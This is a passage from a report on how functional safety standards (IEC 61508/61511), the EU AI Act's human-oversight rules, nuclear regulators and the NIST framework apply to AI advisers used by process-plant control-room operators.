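A cautious analyst can estimate the operator's failure probability with and without the adviser and use the higher figure. The analysis then includes any harm from the adviser but takes no credit for its benefits. This requires the same crew tests as claiming credit would, so the no-credit option saves less work than it appears to.

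Engineers could also adapt Winther and Fredriksen's monitor to check an adviser. A simple, separate program could compare the plant's response with the adviser's prediction. If they differed, the program would replace the advice with a clear notice and direct the crew to the procedure. This would catch some bad advice, but only after the plant had begun to respond to it.

### What functional safety standards allow

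IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level. A level 1 function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and a level 2 function on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. In the example above, withdrawing the operator's credit would raise the trip's required level from 1 to 2.

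IEC 61511 limits the credit for a protection layer in the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. The same limit covers an operator's response to an alarm from that system, so the plant cannot claim a failure probability below 0.1. To claim a lower probability, the plant has to design the alarm and the equipment the operator depends on as a safety instrumented function. HSE's limit of 0.01 for the human part still applies in Britain.

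Honeywell's assistant works within the control system, so under these rules even an excellent assistant of this kind could not raise the operator's risk-reduction credit above a factor of ten. If a plant wanted to claim more credit because of the assistant's advice, the assistant would become part of the safety function and would have to meet the standard itself, which present language models would have great difficulty doing.

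The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and that of IEC 61511 from 2016. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, reported in May 2026 that the next edition of IEC 61508 refers more clearly to AI, through two other documents:

- **ISO/IEC TR 5469**, from 2024, is a technical report on functional safety and AI, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function from AI that is outside it but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act. An adviser with no safety credit fits the second description.
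- **ISO/IEC TS 22440** is a technical specification on the same subject. Its first part covers requirements, so it gives an assessor something more definite to check than the report does.

Vatn and Myklebust criticise the next edition of IEC 61508 for covering human factors only briefly and mostly by implication. They want it to refer to human-factors standards as explicitly as it refers to AI and cybersecurity standards, but they find that few human-factors standards exist for AI. In the meantime they suggest ANSI/HFES 400, an American scale for judging whether a system is ready for the people who will use it. A plant could also adopt the nuclear industry's validation process, even if its own standards do not require it.

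### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and reject its output, and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

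Article 14 does not set a rate at which overseers must catch errors. A provider might point to a clear display, a button for closing the panel and a warning about automation bias, but none of these shows that a crew would reject a convincing wrong diagnosis in the five minutes available. Simulator runs with wrong advice would test that. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. The concern is fair, because people with the adviser in the formaldehyde experiment were apparently less able to predict the effects of their actions.

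An adviser can count as high-risk in two ways, depending on where a plant uses it and for what. The first is as a safety component of critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An adviser in a power station could qualify, but chemical plants and refineries are not on the list. The second is as a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws.

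In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the European Union's definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider decides the intended purpose, and the regulation's preamble says that systems intended solely to assist users or optimise performance do not meet the intended-purpose criterion.

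A vendor that markets its adviser only as an aid to operators therefore has a good argument that the adviser has no safety function. The second test might still apply, though it is unclear whether software that works as designed but gives a wrong diagnosis has "malfunctioned". The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk, but the Commission says the examples are not exhaustive.

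The first test has the same weakness as giving an adviser no safety credit, because both depend on the adviser's intended purpose, while the danger comes from how operators use it. A vendor could avoid the oversight rules by disclaiming any safety purpose, and its customers' crews could still come to depend on the advice in an emergency.

The regulation also delayed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records its final approval on 29 June. As of December 2026, the dates are:

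| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under listed EU laws | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 is not yet binding on any adviser. Systems on the market before the relevant date do not have to meet the new rules until their design changes significantly. Plants that lock the software version for safety reasons therefore have an awkward incentive to keep it locked, because that version could remain outside the oversight rules indefinitely. Vendors that frequently update their advisers will have to judge which updates are significant.

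Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever its risk class. The July 2026 changes clarify that companies need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. For a control room, these measures could include training on the AI adviser's known errors.

### Whether the Act fits process safety

Ringstad and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats risk as a perceived threat to social and human values, which does not match the idea of risk in safety-critical industries. This criticism is partly unfair, because the Act covers health and physical safety and defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, a definition process-safety engineers would recognise.

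In applying that definition, the Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose and sector, whereas a process-safety analyst starts with a particular accident, estimates how often it could happen and asks which barriers would stop it. Two advisory systems with the same stated purpose could fall into the same legal class even if one monitored a water tank and the other an exothermic reactor.

Ringstad and colleagues also object that much of AI risk management relies on people as the final barrier and assumes they can oversee the system. Process-safety practice supports this objection, since plants with automatic trips do not rely on operators alone.

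The EU does not appear to have replied directly. The closest thing to a reply is in the preamble to the 2026 regulation. According to that passage, the high-risk rules deal with dangers specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and complement existing product laws. Companies can include these dangers in the risk management they already do. This is a reasonable answer for a manufacturer of pressure equipment, but it helps a chemical plant less, because the EU's main law on major chemical accidents, the Seveso III Directive, is not one of those product laws.

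### Nuclear regulators and the NIST framework

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators tie risk management to the consequences of an AI failure and to how much autonomy the AI has. They also advise developers to build on existing safety engineering and to consider human and organisational factors. An AI that only advises operators has little autonomy but, like an alarm filter, can strongly influence what they do, so a reviewer should consider both its autonomy and its influence.

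Regulators have since become more open to AI. Bye recalls that only a few years ago the nuclear industry would hardly mention it, but regulators now take part in "sandboxing" exercises such as the Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project. At an NRC conference in March 2026, one session proposed that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". Bye disagrees and wants the industry to define the boundaries first, then set requirements for each according to its risk. Bye thinks a change in technology should not change the final safety requirements.

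The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It groups the work under four functions, which a plant could apply to an adviser as follows:

| Function | For the reactor's adviser |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may approve an update or switch the adviser off |
| Map | Describe the crew, the procedure and the emergencies in which the crew will use the advice |
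| Measure | Test how often the advice is wrong and how often crews fail after following it |
| Manage | Restrict, repair or withdraw the adviser if the results are too poor |

Ringstad and colleagues describe the framework and its supporting material as a matrix with hundreds of entries. They argue that very detailed approaches are hard to follow and can become disconnected from the setting where people will use the AI. A plant can avoid these problems by starting from a specific accident, such as the runaway reaction, and choosing the entries relevant to it. The plant also has to set its own limit on acceptable risk, because the framework does not provide one.
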